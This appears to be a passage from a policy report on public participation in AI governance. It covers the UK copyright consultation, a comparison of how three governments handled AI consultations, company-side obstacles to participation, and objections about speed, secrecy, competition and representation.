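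Writers, musicians and publishers campaigned against the UK government's copyright proposal. Elton John and Paul McCartney were the most prominent critics, according to ALCS's *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview published by a society that collects money for authors. On the day the consultation closed in February 2025, more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest. In Parliament, the film director Baroness Kidron won repeated votes in the Lords for a duty on developers to disclose their training material, but the Commons kept rejecting it. Under the compromise described in Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the government agreed to publish an economic assessment and a full report by 18 March 2026.

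By then it had 11,520 responses. Of the roughly 10,000 submitted through its website, 88 per cent supported requiring licences in all cases, 7 per cent supported no change and 3 per cent supported the government's preferred option, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License* (2025) quotes the Writers' Guild complaining of "industrial-scale theft". Many respondents used campaigners' template letters, so the percentages, like those from the GM Nation? forms, don't reliably measure national opinion. The plan also had little support among developers and researchers, because some thought it was stricter than the rules abroad.

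In the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers wrote that they no longer preferred the opt-out, citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in the industry and in other countries.

This is the clearest change of course after any of the exercises on AI, because the government's earlier intention is on record. The responses alone probably did not cause it. Most people who answered the 2021 consultation on gene-edited organisms also opposed the government, which went ahead anyway. The copyright campaigners had advantages that those respondents lacked, including famous supporters, an industry that ministers wanted to protect and allies in the Lords who could hold up a bill. Ministers also had no equivalent of the scientific advice they had relied on in 2021. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence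 impact assessment* contains no monetary values for the options and has no preferred option.

The campaigners stopped a proposal but did not get what they had asked for. The law stayed as it was, in practice the option that 7 per cent had chosen. Ministers said they would not reform it until they were confident reforms would work. The delay may suit developers, since the government expects most training to take place in countries with looser rules.

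Progress since then has been slow. In his petition *Protect creators' rights*, Edward Phelan asked for a legal duty to disclose training material. It gathered more than 10,000 signatures, and the government replied in August 2026 that it would look at best practice as part of a review. In October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture and media committee, wrote to the minister for creative industries (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She said it was unclear which minister was now in charge and that the government had not yet set out what regulatory action it intended. She also asked about a consultation on digital replicas, AI copies of a person's voice or face, which had been due that summer. The same month, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) reported that Australia was considering its own opt-out.

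### What three governments did with public comments

Most governments that consult the public on AI use an online form. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, compared how Australia, Colombia and the United States handled the replies. They chose these countries because all three published the comments they received, came from different regions and had not appeared together in the pair's earlier work. Choosing countries that published comments probably makes the sample more open than average, so the results may make governments in general look better than they are.

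| | Australia, 2023 | United States, 2024 | Colombia, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | National plan for AI |
| Time to reply | Two months | Five weeks | Nine days |
| Responses | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| What officials published afterwards | A response linking concerns to planned measures | A report that did not show how comments had shaped it | A final plan, six days after the deadline |

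In Colombia, the ministry released the draft plan two days before the consultation opened, and one respondent had trouble finding it. More than half of the replies came from academics. The ministry told the researchers that it had carefully analysed the comments and used them, but the final plan kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, which seems to have confused many respondents.

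Aaronson and Moreno conclude that all three governments informed and consulted people, but that none was "responsive". On their own evidence, this seems too harsh on Australia. Australian officials held town halls and roundtables, answered points from named submissions and set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards, which many respondents had wanted. The group lasted only until September 2024, which may be a stronger criticism. The researchers could see only what officials had documented, and a comment can change a civil servant's mind without being recorded. Still, people who never see an effect have little reason to reply next time. Across the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, only 32 per cent of people think their government would be likely to adopt views expressed in a consultation.

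### Obstacles inside the companies

Company engagement has its own problems, and the best account of them predates the 2023 exercises. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked in commercial AI labs and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. Interviewees liked the idea of public participation, and several thought companies owed it to the people their products affect, but few could describe an example from their own company.

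They gave several reasons. Good participation is expensive, and few AI researchers are trained to run it. Nobody was clearly responsible for it, and the people who took it on got little credit from their employers. Publishing the methods could reveal commercial information or attract bad publicity. General-purpose models made participation harder, because it is difficult to ask people about a system that could be used for almost anything. One interviewee recalled a discussion of AI models in general that the company found too unfocused to be useful.

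Some described pressure to get a convenient result, and one recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person said colleagues had treated a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair. Several others worried about "participation washing", in which a company uses public involvement to look responsible.

The sample was small, and most of the interviewees already cared about participation, so typical employees probably knew even less about it. Three years later, some of the findings look dated. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published data from their exercises, which weakens the point about secrecy, and OpenAI has assigned the work to a named team. The study's central finding, that participants have no power to decide anything, still holds.

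### Which decisions the public has been offered

AI companies and governments decide not only how models behave but also what material developers may use, where to put data centres, and whether and how fast to build more powerful systems.

| Decision | Who has asked the public | What say people had |
|---|---|---|
| How a chatbot answers | Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | Advice that the company could adopt or ignore |
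| What material developers may train on | British government | A consultation and a campaign that stopped one proposal |
| Where data centres go | Local councils, through planning | Residents have sometimes blocked a project |
| Whether and how fast to build more powerful models | None of the exercises described here | Elections, protests and lawsuits |

The companies have offered the public a say mainly on the first decision, while the polls and protests are mostly about the others. For example, having a thousand people help make a chatbot fairer would not address the concerns of someone who expects it to take her job.

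The format reinforces this limit. Anthropic's researchers removed statements such as "The AI should report illegal activity" because no training principle could give the model that ability. That rule was sensible for writing training principles, but it would also have excluded any statement that the company should not build the model or should wait.

Companies can reasonably reply that lay people are good judges of how a chatbot should talk to them, and that elected governments should decide how fast the industry moves. So far, though, governments have offered the public little more than companies have. According to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026), most efforts at participation in AI only inform or consult people. The study draws on interviews with nine members of North Carolina's AI Leadership Council and 49 policy documents from 19 states. North Carolina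 tells its agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but gives those people no right to demand notice, and its procedures for challenging an AI-assisted decision are only advisory. The state has set dates for closing these gaps. Until then, it is easier for officials to find out which AI systems they run than for residents to contest what those systems do.

None of these exercises is likely to have changed national opinion. Anthropic's participants were about one in every 260,000 American adults.

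### Speed, secrecy, competition and representation

Developers can argue, with some justification, that AI moves too fast for public deliberation. By the time OpenAI published its survey, its models no longer handled risky requests as they did in the sample answers people had ranked. But rules about behaviour usually outlast any one model, and the exercise on medical advice, vaccines and wars took only two weeks. The bigger problem with speed is that participants have little time to think. Anthropic's exercise asked people to vote on single statements and left the model to settle conflicts between them. OpenAI's participants judged each case separately, without having to weigh, for example, adults' freedom to read erotica against the protection of children.

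AI companies have consulted people about values without revealing how their models work, so secrecy is a weak objection to that kind of consultation. It is a stronger objection to consulting people about what to build next, because they cannot give a useful opinion on a system they do not know exists, and a company that told the public its plans would also be telling its rivals. The lay board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, dealt with a version of this problem in 1976 by getting the right to ask for laboratory plans, but Harvard, unlike the AI companies, was not competing to sell a product.

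Competition puts any one company that gives the public real power at a disadvantage. If one lab lets a panel delay a model, its rivals may release theirs first, and the public gains nothing from the delay. Rules that apply to every company would remove much of that disadvantage within a country, though not between countries. Most interviewees in the study of commercial labs wanted some kind of regulation to encourage participation, and two suggested copying American rules that involve patients in the approval of medical devices. One warned that companies would look for ways around any such rules.

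The last objection is that participants do not represent everyone affected. Anthropic's were all American and already knew something about generative AI, and OpenAI's could all read English. Better sampling can fix some of this. But companies sell the same chatbot in many countries, and sampling cannot settle which country's majority should decide what it says about religion or sex. OpenAI acknowledges that no single default will satisfy everyone, and is considering several sets of defaults for people with different values. That might work for how a chatbot talks, because each user can have a different version, but neighbours who disagree about a data centre need one decision that applies to all of them.
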